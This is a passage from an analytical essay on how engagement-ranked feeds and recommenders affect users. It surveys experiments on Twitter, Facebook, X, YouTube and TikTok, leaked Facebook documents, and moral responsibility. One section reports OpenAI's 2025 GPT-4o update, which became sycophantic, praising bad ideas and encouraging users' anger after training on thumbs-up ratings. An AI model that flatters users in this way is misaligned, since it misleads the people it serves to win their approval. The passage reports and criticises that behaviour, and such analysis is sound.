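Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person, from the ten tweets out of about twenty that the person most wanted to see. It was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement-based feed. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People also saw fewer tweets from political opponents. When the researchers broke ties by choosing the less hostile tweets, hostility fell without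 this loss of opponents' tweets. However, twenty tweets is a small pool, and engagement ranking had picked half of them. People might welcome polite tweets from opponents if the pool included some.

People's answers to such questions are imperfect evidence of what they want. Some may say they want less anger because that sounds better, or reject an upsetting tweet about a war that they would on reflection be glad to have read. A recommender can also influence the answers. In an early series of laboratory experiments, Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) showed people a system's predicted rating for a television programme before they watched it. When the researchers secretly raised or lowered the prediction, viewers' ratings moved in the same direction. A company that trains its recommender on ratings may therefore be training it partly on the recommender's earlier predictions.

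The Twitter comparison avoids that problem because it displayed no predicted ratings. But it captures only one moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The algorithm also influences the chronological feed, since people often follow accounts that it first showed them.

### Whether people use more than they want to

Someone can approve of every tweet she reads and still wish she had stopped an hour earlier. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (*Digital Addiction*, 2021) studied this kind of regret in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

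The researchers gave a random group of participants a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app. A new limit took effect the next day. When someone reached the limit, the tool blocked the app. In most cases they couldn't lift the block immediately, whereas people can do so with the limits built into most phones.

Participants didn't have to set limits and weren't paid to, but 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept using them into the last weeks of the experiment. Over 12 weeks, the group with the tool spent 22 minutes a day less on the six apps than the other participants, a reduction of 16%. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to have the tool for three weeks. People would probably not pay to limit their own phone use unless they expected to use their phones more than they wanted to.

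The researchers also offered a separately chosen random group $2.50 for every hour its members cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, it stayed lower than other participants' use, by 19 minutes a day (about a third of the original reduction) in the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day (about a fifth) in the three weeks after that.

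This is evidence of habit, because using the apps less now makes people use them less later. Presumably using them more has the opposite effect. The theoretical arguments depend on the assumption that a platform can affect tomorrow's engagement by changing the user today, as item B did with Ruth. The payments show that the total time real people spend on the apps now affects the total time they spend weeks later, but they don't show this for any particular kind of content. A habit isn't necessarily bad, since people may use an app more because they have learned to get more out of it.

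Allcott and colleagues combined both results in an economic model and estimated that people would use these apps 48 minutes a day less, or 31%, if they had no self-control problems. This is more than twice the 22-minute reduction they measured, because the model also removes the habit built up by years of overuse. The larger figure depends on assumptions, such as that habits fade by a constant proportion in each period, but most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried made it larger.

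People differ a great deal. In *Digital addiction*, a restatement of the results for policymakers, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes to daily use for 22% of participants but more than 100 minutes for 13%. At the start of the experiment, about 42% wanted no change in how long they spent on their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth.

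Participants underestimated their future use by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, so the assumption in Kleinberg and colleagues' model that people correctly foresee how long they will stay on an app is roughly right on average. Participants also correctly predicted that the payments would have a lasting effect.

But they barely acted on this knowledge. The researchers told them about the payments three weeks in advance, and someone who accounted for her own habits would have started cutting down early to make the paid weeks easier. Participants made only about 12% of the early reduction that the model predicts for such a person. This is some evidence that, as suggested earlier, people can know about an influence and still fail to resist it.

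Using social media less made people only slightly better off by their own account. The payments raised an overall measure of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. The limits raised it by 0.04, which could be due to chance. Most of the gain came from better concentration and less distraction, and neither treatment had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. These interventions lasted weeks, so the results might not show what years of lower use would do.

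The researchers estimate that self-control problems cost Americans about $20 billion a year in lost value. They also cite estimates that a single platform can be worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users, beyond what it costs them. If these figures are roughly right, most people overuse something they are still much better off having.

The experiment was also done before short videos came to dominate many feeds, and its participants were volunteers with an average age of 34. The surveys guided them through setting limits that matched their ideal use, which probably made the limits more effective than a button in a settings menu would be.

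More importantly for recommenders, the experiment didn't change how any app ranked its content. People can also overuse a chronological feed or a web browser, and browsers were among the six apps. To measure how much ranking contributes to overuse, researchers could randomly assign people to a ranked or a chronological feed and then offer the limits to half of each group. If engagement ranking exploits weak self-control, the limits should reduce use more among people with the ranked feed.

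### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The best-known experiments on political opinions came from a collaboration between academics and Meta during the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess and colleagues, 2023) compared a random group of users, who were given a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December, with others who kept the usual ranked feed. More than 20,000 people took part on Facebook, and more than 20,000 on Instagram. Those with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content. But the researchers found no significant effect on political attitudes, including affective polarisation, which means disliking the other party and its supporters more than one's own.

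In a companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut by about a third how much 23,377 people saw from sources that shared their politics. These people saw more from the other side and less uncivil language. The researchers had chosen eight attitudes to measure, including ideological extremity, opinions of the candidates and belief in false claims, and detected no change in any of them. The collaboration also tried removing reshared posts, which didn't change attitudes either, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, the Niskanen Center's interview with Guess.

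Liu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos, and gave nearly 9,000 people in four experiments either balanced or politically slanted recommendations. The slanted recommendations had similarly limited effects on opinions about policy. But exposure was brief, so these experiments can't rule out a slow change over months of watching.

The chronological-feed study is disputed because Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranked feed during the experiment to make misinformation about the election less visible. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Guess and colleagues didn't report these changes. The study found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, which makes Facebook's ranking appear to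 protect users from misinformation. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after election day, which suggests that the emergency changes account for much of the difference.

A rough calculation suggests that about half of the ranked feed's advantage over the chronological feed would remain without the emergency changes. Suppose Facebook's ordinary ranked feed has 100 untrustworthy items in a given number of posts, and the emergency changes reduce this to 76. If 76 is 40.9% less than the figure for the chronological feed, the chronological feed has about 129. The ordinary ranked feed would then have about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. This estimate is rough because the two groups of researchers defined "untrustworthy" differently, and because the drop that Bagchi and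 colleagues measured began on 3 November, when the experiment had been running for almost six weeks.

The dispute matters less for the finding about attitudes, because the two feeds still differed substantially and people's opinions didn't change. But emergency changes that Meta later withdrew made the ranked feed cleaner than usual for about half of the experiment, so we can't assume that the result holds for Facebook's ordinary feed.

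Another problem, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, is that people with the chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose feeds were ranked. If the ranking influenced what those friends read and shared, it also indirectly affected the chronological group, which would make the two groups more alike.

### X in 2023 and 2024

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on X that the researchers ran without the platform's help. They reordered the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. Their software used a language model to find posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and moved them up or down the feed while people browsed. People who saw fewer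 of these posts felt warmer towards the other party and people who saw more felt colder, by about two points on a 100-point scale.

In that experiment, the researchers deliberately changed how much political hostility people saw. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, instead tested the feed as X designed it. In the summer of 2023, they paid active American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, assigned at random, and 4,965 people completed the study. About 76% had already been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest had been using the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

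| Feed before → feed during the experiment | Lacks a positive view of Zelensky | Thinks the investigations into Trump are unacceptable | Follows a conservative account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological → chronological | 33.4% | 19.6% | 8.0% |
| Chronological → algorithmic | 40.9% | 25.2% | 11.7% |
| Algorithmic → algorithmic | 41.0% | 23.4% | 9.8% |
| Algorithmic → chronological | 40.2% | 22.4% | 10.0% |

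Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved opinions in a conservative direction. The shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on a combined measure of opinions about policy and current events. Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off changed almost nothing. This group was about three times as large as the other, so its size doesn't explain the lack of a clear effect, and the reported figures make it unlikely that switching off reversed even a quarter of the 0.12.

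Neither switch affected which party people identified with, how much they disliked the other party, or their well-being. Opinions changed mostly among Republicans and independents, and hardly at all among Democrats.

Some participants also let the researchers record the first 100 posts each feed would show them. The algorithmic feed contained about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones than the chronological feed. It also had 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations.

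People who switched the algorithm on also became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts they would still see if they switched back to the chronological feed. By the end, their chronological feeds contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Gauthier and colleagues think this explains much of the asymmetry.

### Why some feeds changed opinions and others did not

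The length of the experiments doesn't explain why those on X found effects and those on Facebook and Instagram didn't. People on X responded within ten days in one experiment and seven weeks in the other, while people on Facebook and Instagram didn't respond in three months. An experiment lasting years might still find an effect on Facebook.

The X feed experiment and the Meta studies got different results partly because of what they measured. Neither found an effect on party loyalty or affective polarisation, but the X feed experiment found effects on policy priorities and views of current events. Most people have identified with a party for years, and a few weeks of posts are unlikely to change that. They may have weaker opinions about a criminal investigation that is in the news that month.

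But Piccardi and colleagues did change affective polarisation, and in less time. The most likely explanation is that they moved only hostile posts, while switching between whole feeds changes many things at once. For example, X's algorithm also shows people 21.5% more posts from entertainment accounts, which may have no effect on political feelings or even calm them. The two results are compatible because hostile posts can make people dislike the other party more, even though choosing X's algorithmic feed over its chronological one doesn't have that effect overall.

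The platforms also differ. Political news and information made up only a small fraction of what people saw on Facebook in 2020, whereas many people go to X for politics. Facebook's ranking may therefore have had less political content to act on.

Whether an experiment turns ranking on or off may matter most. Guess and colleagues turned it off for Facebook users who were used to it, and found no effect on their opinions. Turning it off had no effect on X either, but turning it on did. One would expect the Facebook result if ranking had changed people's opinions years earlier and the changes had lasted, but also if ranking had never changed them. To tell which is true, researchers would need people who had never had a ranked feed, and there are probably few of them left on Facebook.

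Even on X, the asymmetry might have another cause. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but they acknowledge that the groups may still differ in ways they didn't measure. For instance, people who turn an algorithm off themselves may care more about control, and may react differently when someone pays them to turn it on.

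Lasting changes in opinion wouldn't in themselves be evidence of manipulation. As Ashton and Franklin point out, welcome and unwelcome changes can look the same from outside. Someone persuaded by a good argument for stricter border control has no reason to change her mind back when she stops seeing such arguments, and someone misled by activists may also keep her new opinion. The experiment measured how far people's opinions moved, but not whether the posts gave them reasons or bypassed their judgement.

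Like companies' A/B tests, all these experiments miss effects that reach both groups, such as creators writing more angry posts because ranking rewards such posts. Milli and colleagues say this is one reason their comparison may understate the effects of engagement ranking, and the same problem applies to the Meta studies.

### Why the feed ranked posts as it did

Even if X's algorithm made some users more conservative in 2023, engagement ranking may not have done this by itself. The algorithm may have favoured conservative posts because they drew more engagement. This would fit the finding that posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. But X's staff could also have favoured conservative posts on purpose, since the experiment took place after Elon Musk had bought the company. Gauthier and colleagues say that the effects depend on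 the owner's preferences, but they also cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Musk bought the company.

These explanations predict the same results for users but differ on whether anyone intended the effect. The experiment could not measure intent, because it only assigned people to a feed and recorded what happened to them. The outcome would have been the same whether a person or a training process had chosen the posts.

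Milli and colleagues knew somewhat more about the ranking they studied, because Twitter published its code about a month after they collected their data. The code ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Angry political tweets therefore probably rose because the model predicted that people would respond to them. But the code does not show whether the model had only learned that people respond to such tweets, or whether years of testing had also favoured versions that made people more responsive to anger. Testing the second possibility directly would require the comparison that Kasirzadeh and Evans used to define user tampering, and that comparison is possible only in a simulation.

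Researchers could get closer with the company's help, by training and testing several versions of a recommender that differ only in how far ahead they look, and comparing their effects on people. But Carroll and colleagues note that companies rarely let outsiders study a running system's effects, since the results might damage their reputation. Even with permission, Guess and colleagues, who had registered their plans in advance, were studying a feed that Meta was free to change. Bagchi and colleagues say the public still doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 emergency changes took effect, or what each of them did.

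## Audits and company records of real platforms

Researchers can record what a platform shows people without the company's help. Leaked documents and companies' own statements sometimes reveal what staff wanted and what they noticed. This evidence is messier than a good experiment, but it is about recommenders that people actually use.

### Bots, volunteers and counterfactual bots

Researchers can audit a recommender cheaply with automated test accounts, often called bots or sock puppets. A script opens a browser, plays videos the researchers chose, and records what the platform recommends. Because the researchers control each account's history, they can tell how it affects the recommendations. But the script needs a rule for what to play next, such as always playing the top recommendation, and few people choose videos that way.

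Volunteers can instead donate their browsing histories or install an extension that records what they watch. Researchers then see real choices, but not what the same people would have chosen without the recommendations. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who is looking at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. By counting such clicks, analysts had credited recommenders with roughly 10–30% of a site's activity and revenue, but many of those shoppers would have searched for the product anyway. YouTube's claim that recommendations account for 70% of viewing time may overstate their effect for the same reason.

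Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined the two methods. Several bots first watch the same videos that a real person watched, so that YouTube has the same information about each bot. One bot then keeps copying that person, while the others follow recommendations. Any consistent difference between the first bot and the others must come from how the person's choices differ from the recommender's.

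### The dispute over YouTube and extremism

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". According to *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation*, she reported that videos of Donald Trump led to recommendations of white supremacists and Holocaust deniers, and that videos of Bernie Sanders led to left-wing conspiracy theories. YouTube presumably didn't want this, but a system built to maximise viewing time might have learned that people keep watching if each video is a little more extreme than the last.

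Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, made the first large attempt to check for radicalization on the platform. They compared mainstream media channels with three other groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consists of academics and podcasters who discuss subjects such as race and IQ, the Alt-lite flirts with white supremacist ideas while disowning them, and the Alt-right openly supports ideas such as a white ethnostate. Outsiders can see who commented on a video but not who watched it, so the researchers used 72 million comments to follow people from one group of channels to another.

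Of the commenters with light exposure to Alt-right channels in 2018, 23.3% had earlier commented only on Alt-lite channels and 7.6% only on Intellectual Dark Web channels. The corresponding share for mainstream media channels never exceeded 6%. Some commenters could have been critics, but only five of the 900 randomly chosen comments that the researchers read criticised the video.

These percentages measure how much of a small audience came from a larger one, so they can make a rare move seem common. Suppose the Alt-lite had 200,000 commenters and the Alt-right had 4,000. If 23.3% of the Alt-right's commenters came from the Alt-lite, that would be 932 people, or fewer than one in 200 of the Alt-lite's commenters. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also tracked commenters forward in time and found a consistent movement towards the Alt-right, but they say their work gives little insight into why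 people moved.

To examine the role of YouTube's recommender, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected more than two million recommendations in mid-2019 and simulated users who clicked on five in a row at random. Of the simulated users who started from Alt-lite channels, about 4% found an Alt-right channel through recommended channels, but only about 0.05% did through recommended videos. The recommendations weren't personalised, and the researchers warn that personalised ones might give a completely different picture.

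In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues gave 100,000 bots viewing histories. Each bot watched 100 videos for 30 seconds each, all from one of five political positions ranging from very left to very right. It then followed YouTube's top "up next" recommendation as many as 20 times in a row.

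The researchers estimated a video's politics from the people who had tweeted about it. They counted how many well-known conservatives (R) and liberals (L) those people followed, and calculated

slant = (R − L)/(R + L)

A video whose tweeters followed 30 conservatives and 10 liberals would score +0.5, on a scale from −1 to +1.

YouTube mostly recommended videos that matched a partisan bot's history. The first video on the homepage was a very-right video for 65.5% of very-right bots and a very-left video for 58% of very-left bots. But following recommendations led bots to only slightly more extreme videos. The average slant of the very-right videos that very-right bots watched rose from 0.77 to 0.79.

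*YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the same audit, described a rise from 0.78 to 0.83 as "increasingly radical content". The published version calls the changes too small to matter politically, which is the better reading because someone who watched 20 videos in a row would hardly notice the difference.

Haroon and colleagues were more worried that the share of recommendations from channels on published lists of "problematic" ones rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and that 36% of the bots encountered at least one such channel. These figures can both be true because small chances add up. At 2% a step, a third of all bots would encounter one within 20 steps. The 36% also covers very different kinds of channels, because the lists include socialists, religious conservatives and the Intellectual Dark Web (which in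 Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' data includes Joe Rogan's podcast) as well as white nationalists.

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) studied real YouTube users. In the second half of 2020, 1,181 American adults let a browser extension record which YouTube videos they watched and which ones YouTube recommended alongside them. The researchers distinguished extremist channels, such as those of white supremacists, from "alternative" ones, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised.

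| Kind of channel | Participants who watched any | Share of all videos watched | Views from people subscribed to a channel of that kind | Participants responsible for 80% of views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist | 6.1% | 0.51% | 84.7% | 1.1% |
| Alternative | 15.4% | 2.96% | 92.9% | 1.9% |
| Mainstream media | 43.5% | 3.57% | 61.6% | 3.8% |

Among participants who subscribed to no alternative or extremist channel, only 3% watched a video from one after YouTube recommended it. People often arrived through links on other websites. Viewers of these channels also differed from other people before the study began. A 2018 survey had measured many participants' hostility towards women, and Chen and colleagues' model predicts less than a minute of alternative videos a week for the least hostile and more than six hours for the most hostile. The second figure is very uncertain, ranging from about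 one hour to 32, but predicted viewing clearly rises with hostility.

Chen and colleagues call their count of people led to extremist channels a lower bound. Their extension covered only volunteers using desktop browsers, and susceptible people may have been radicalised before YouTube changed its recommender in 2019. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* points out that a recommendation may have introduced viewers to a channel they subscribe to, so a subscription doesn't prove that they found it unaided.

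YouTube also recommended more alternative videos to people who were already watching one. On the page of an alternative video, 48% of the recommendations led to others. Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers, told Newswise that YouTube hosts such channels for free and funnels their videos to subscribers (*Subscriptions fuel extreme YouTube video views*).

*Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* covers seven studies of extremist content, six of which implicate the recommender in pathways to it. Those pathways can exist without many people taking them. One of the six studies seems to be an earlier report by Chen and colleagues, in which 9.2% of participants watched an extremist channel. According to Haroon and colleagues' summary of that report, fewer than 1% of the recommendations that participants followed led to an extremist channel.

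### Why bots and people give different answers

Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, ask why extreme videos get so few viewers through recommendations if the recommender favours them. To answer this, they simulate a platform with 600 users, 600 items and five political topics. The recommender suggests whatever similar users have chosen and has no information about politics. The extreme topics differ from the others only in that they appeal strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest.

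When simulated users picked recommendations at random, as some bots do, the recommender offered them a growing share of extreme items. For users who started with one far-right item, for example, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 rounds. People who like a niche topic tend to choose many of the same items, so a user who clicks on one of those items by chance soon looks like someone who shares that interest.

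Users who picked according to their tastes broke this cycle. Suppose a list of 20 recommendations includes two extreme videos. A bot that chooses at random plays one of them 10% of the time. A person who values each extreme video at 1 and each of the other 18 at 10, and chooses in proportion to value, has a 2/(2 + 180), or about 1%, chance of playing an extreme one. Her choices then give the recommender little basis for treating her as an extremist.

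In the simulation, users who chose according to their tastes never picked extreme items more often than they would have from the whole catalogue without a recommender, even if they started on the far right. By that standard, the recommender reduced extreme viewing, although an audit using a bot would have shown that it promoted such videos. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say the same could happen with videos about Japanese carpentry.

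They compare their model to an existence proof, since it shows that the two kinds of finding can both be true but not that YouTube works this way. The model also keeps everyone's tastes fixed, so nobody in it could change as Ruth did.

Some people do sometimes accept recommendations as automatically as a bot would. YouTube normally plays its top recommendation when a video ends, and a tired or lonely viewer may let it. Average viewing habits are good evidence of how many people a recommender leads to a particular kind of video, but weaker evidence of its effect on the viewers who resist it least.

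### Testing the recommender against the viewer's own choices

Hosseinmardi and colleagues took their bots' viewing histories from a representative panel of Americans who let a research company record their desktop browsing in 2021 and 2022. Only about 1% of the histories were mostly far-right, so the researchers oversampled them. Of the 125 histories they used, 93 were far-right and 32 were centrist. Each bot watched 60 videos from one person's history. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the others chose 60 from YouTube's recommendations.

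For centrists, it made little difference whether the bot copied the person or followed recommendations. For far-right viewers, the bots that followed recommendations ended up watching less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. This gap widened by about 0.003 for each additional far-right video among the first 60 a person had watched. The scale has a standard deviation of 0.08, so about 27 more far-right videos would widen the gap by one standard deviation.

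The researchers also looked at people who had just watched several far-right videos in a row. Earlier work had found that these people go on to watch more such videos, perhaps because the recommender overreacts. But bots that followed the recommendations from that point again watched videos that were less partisan than the ones the person chose. The person seems to have kept watching far-right videos because their interests had changed, not because YouTube had suddenly started pushing them.

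In another experiment, bots with far-right histories switched to watching what a centrist would watch. After they had watched about 30 videos, far-right videos disappeared from the recommendations beside each video, regardless of the length of the far-right history. The homepage changed more slowly, especially for bots with long histories, and still showed a few far-right videos when the experiment ended. A user who wants to stop seeing far-right videos will therefore still see some for a while when opening YouTube.

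This experiment is the best evidence that YouTube's recommender wasn't making far-right viewers more extreme in early 2023. But it doesn't show what these viewers would have watched without a recommender, because their real viewing histories include videos they found through recommendations. The experiment compares always following recommendations with following them only when one wants to.

The study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues also doesn't show where the viewers' preferences came from. Suppose the app has hooked Ruth on item B, and she now searches for it herself. A bot that copied her history and then followed a mix of recommendations might well watch less B than she does. The researchers would attribute the difference to her own preference, even though the app created that preference. They limit their conclusions to the period after 2019 because nobody outside YouTube can recreate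 the earlier recommender.

### Audits of TikTok

TikTok plays one video after another, and users mostly decide only how long to stay on each, so bots that watch whatever comes next are more realistic there than on YouTube. *TikTok's Recommendations Skewed Towards Republican Content During the 2024 U.S. Presidential Race* (Ibrahim et al., 2025) reports 323 experiments with bots that had first watched videos favouring one party. Bots with a Republican history got about 12% more videos that matched their politics than bots with a Democratic history did, while the Democratic bots got about 7.5% more videos from the opposing side.

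The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how many likes, views and comments the videos had. This makes popularity a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show that anyone at TikTok wanted the difference. The recommender may have learned from watch time, which outsiders can't see. For example, Democrats may linger more on videos they disagree with.

For the audit *Dragged into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), Amnesty International researchers opened three TikTok accounts, posing as 13-year-olds in France, and lingered on videos about sadness. Within about 20 minutes, the feeds consisted almost entirely of videos about mental health, many of them depressing. Two accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes.

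The audit used only three accounts, and the researchers were deliberately looking for this result. They didn't measure how many teenagers have such feeds, or whether the videos made anyone sadder. But the audit shows that a feed can start adapting to an interest in sad videos within one sitting. Someone as lonely as Nora could give it the same signals without meaning to.

### YouTube's successive objectives

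Auditors can use bots to see what a feed does, but they need other evidence to learn what its designers were trying to achieve. Cristos Goodrow, one of YouTube's vice-presidents of engineering, gives the company's account in *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021). YouTube originally measured clicks, intending to help people find videos they would like. It switched to viewing time in 2012 because of clickbait, and kept the change even though views immediately fell by 20%.

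Recommending videos by viewing time also had side effects. Goodrow says that in 2015 YouTube noticed sensational tabloid videos on people's homepages and began to demote them. It also started asking viewers in surveys to give a video they had watched one to five stars. YouTube counts time spent on a video as "valued" only if the rating is four or five. Since most people never fill in a survey, a model predicts how they would have answered.

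In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. It later claimed that the time people spent watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to had fallen by 70%. Chen and colleagues note that nobody had independently checked such claims with data on what people watched. If YouTube's claims are roughly right, both sides of the YouTube dispute may have been right about different years.

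According to Haroon and colleagues, a former employee said that YouTube's recommender promoted problematic videos because they were more engaging, and that the company rejected internal attempts to fix this. Goodrow disputes that such videos are good for business. He reports that demoting tabloid videos raised viewing time by 0.5% over two and a half months.

The two accounts could both be true, because a tabloid video can win the next click and still make people leave sooner or come back less often. A system that ranks by predicted responses might then promote the video even though the company would do better without it. The recommender would then have failed by the company's own standard as well as the viewers'. But Goodrow's figure comes from a company defending itself, and nobody outside the company has seen the test.

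### Facebook's points for comments and anger

Facebook's 2018 change to its News Feed is better documented, because the former employee Frances Haugen copied thousands of internal documents. In January of that year, Mark Zuckerberg said the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. He gave people's well-being as the reason and said he expected them to spend less time on Facebook. According to the *Wall Street Journal*'s 2021 report on the documents, staff also hoped the change would reverse a decline in posting and commenting.

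Facebook's new objective gave one point for a like, five for a reaction such as "love" or "angry", and 30 for a substantial comment. Facebook then adjusted the total according to how close the people involved were to each other. These weights seem sensible for a friend's wedding photographs but less so for a post about immigration, where comments and "angry" reactions may be part of an argument.

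The side effects appeared within a year. In 2018 the head of BuzzFeed, a publisher that depended heavily on Facebook, warned the company that divisive posts were doing unusually well. Political parties in Europe told Facebook they had changed what they posted, and one Polish party estimated that its share of negative posts had risen from about half to 80%. Facebook's own researchers found that misinformation and violent content were especially common among reshared posts.

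Like the staff at Fox News, these parties responded to what the formula rewarded. A party that disliked the change had to choose between posting more attacks and reaching fewer voters.

The *Washington Post* (2021) used the same documents to trace how Facebook weighted the "angry" reaction. Facebook had counted every reaction as worth five likes since 2017, and an employee had warned early on that favouring controversial posts might encourage spam and abuse. By 2019 its data scientists had confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic language. Facebook lowered the angry reaction's weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity on Facebook stayed the same.

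Facebook was slower to protect users' well-being when it expected engagement to fall as a result. In 2020 it stopped boosting political and health posts that its model predicted would spread through long chains of reshares. According to an internal note, Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend this to other subjects, and the company wouldn't do so if it materially reduced "meaningful social interactions", a metric that was supposed to represent people's well-being.

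### A chatbot that flattered its users

The same kind of failure has happened outside recommendation platforms. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become excessively flattering, praising bad ideas and encouraging people's anger and doubts. OpenAI explained what went wrong in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025).

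OpenAI wanted a more helpful model. Among other changes, it added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreeable answers, and the company thinks the new reward weakened an older one that had limited flattery. The year before, a chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues had learned similar behavior from simulated ratings.

The update then passed OpenAI's pre-launch tests, none of which checked for flattery. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the measured results were good, and later called this the wrong decision. It said it would treat such problems as reasons to block future launches, even when A/B tests look good.

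This is an unusually clear description of the outer loop, and it comes from a company that had a strong incentive to appear careful. The model's users noticed the problem within days because flattery is visible in a single answer. When a feed makes people slightly more restless, the effect is less obvious, so they are less likely to complain about it.

### Accident, tolerance and demand

OpenAI's flattering update and YouTube's early clickbait look like accidents. In both cases the company had a reasonable goal, chose a poor measure of it, and changed course after noticing the problem. Both companies could have known beforehand, since OpenAI's testers had voiced doubts and publishers had used misleading headlines long before YouTube existed.

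Facebook's case also began as an accident, but the company knew about the harm after its data scientists' findings in 2019 and still gave weight to the angry reaction until September 2020. Some staff argued for years that it should stop, but nothing in the documents described here suggests that anyone at Facebook was trying to make people angry.

When Facebook stopped rewarding anger, activity stayed the same, and when YouTube demoted tabloid videos, viewing time reportedly rose. Companies often defend themselves by saying that people want what they watch, but these results suggest that the platforms had been showing people more of this content than they came for. Checking whether people leave when a platform stops promoting something is a crude test, because people who are hooked on an app might stay whatever it shows them.

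User demand explains much more of the extremist viewing on YouTube than recommendations do, at least since 2019. Most of the viewing comes from a few people who subscribe to extremist channels, and many of them reach the videos from other sites. YouTube's older recommendation system may have created some of this demand, but the audits can't show how much because none of them followed the same people from before 2019 to after it.

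### What outsiders still cannot see

Outside researchers mostly see a platform through a desktop browser. Neither Chen and colleagues' extension nor Hosseinmardi and colleagues' panel recorded viewing in the mobile apps, where much of it happens. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and YouTube might respond differently to someone who watches at a normal pace.

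Outsiders also can't see which versions of a feed lost the company's A/B tests, or how each version affected users besides changing their engagement. Companies may not know about these other effects either, since they rarely measure effects they aren't looking for.

Leaks and lawsuits fill some of the gaps. The K.G.M. trial in California, for example, made internal documents about social media design public. But such documents mostly record problems that somebody noticed. If a feed learned to keep lonely people watching sad videos and no one at the company ever looked, the company's documents would not mention it.

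## Who is morally responsible for an effect nobody intended

Even if investigators examined every document and line of code behind Nora's feed and found that nobody had wanted lonely people to lose sleep over sad videos, they still might not know whom to blame. People usually blame someone for a harm only if she had some control over it and knew, or should have known, what she was doing. But a model picked Nora's videos using patterns it had learned from other users, and dozens of employees each built a small part of the system around it. *The Users Aren't Alright* (2022), a paper on recommendations that endanger people with mental illness, asks who is accountable for recommendations that no one would intend to make.

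Blame is only one kind of responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* contrasts it with positive responsibility, the duties people have because of their roles or relationships. A doctor on duty is responsible for her patients before anything has gone wrong. So people at the company may owe Nora something even if none of them deserves blame.

### The responsibility gap

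Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines break the usual way of assigning responsibility. Ordinarily, a manual describes what a machine will do, and an operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for what it does when it works as described. If it does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. But a learning machine keeps changing after it leaves the factory, so no manual can describe exactly what it will do.

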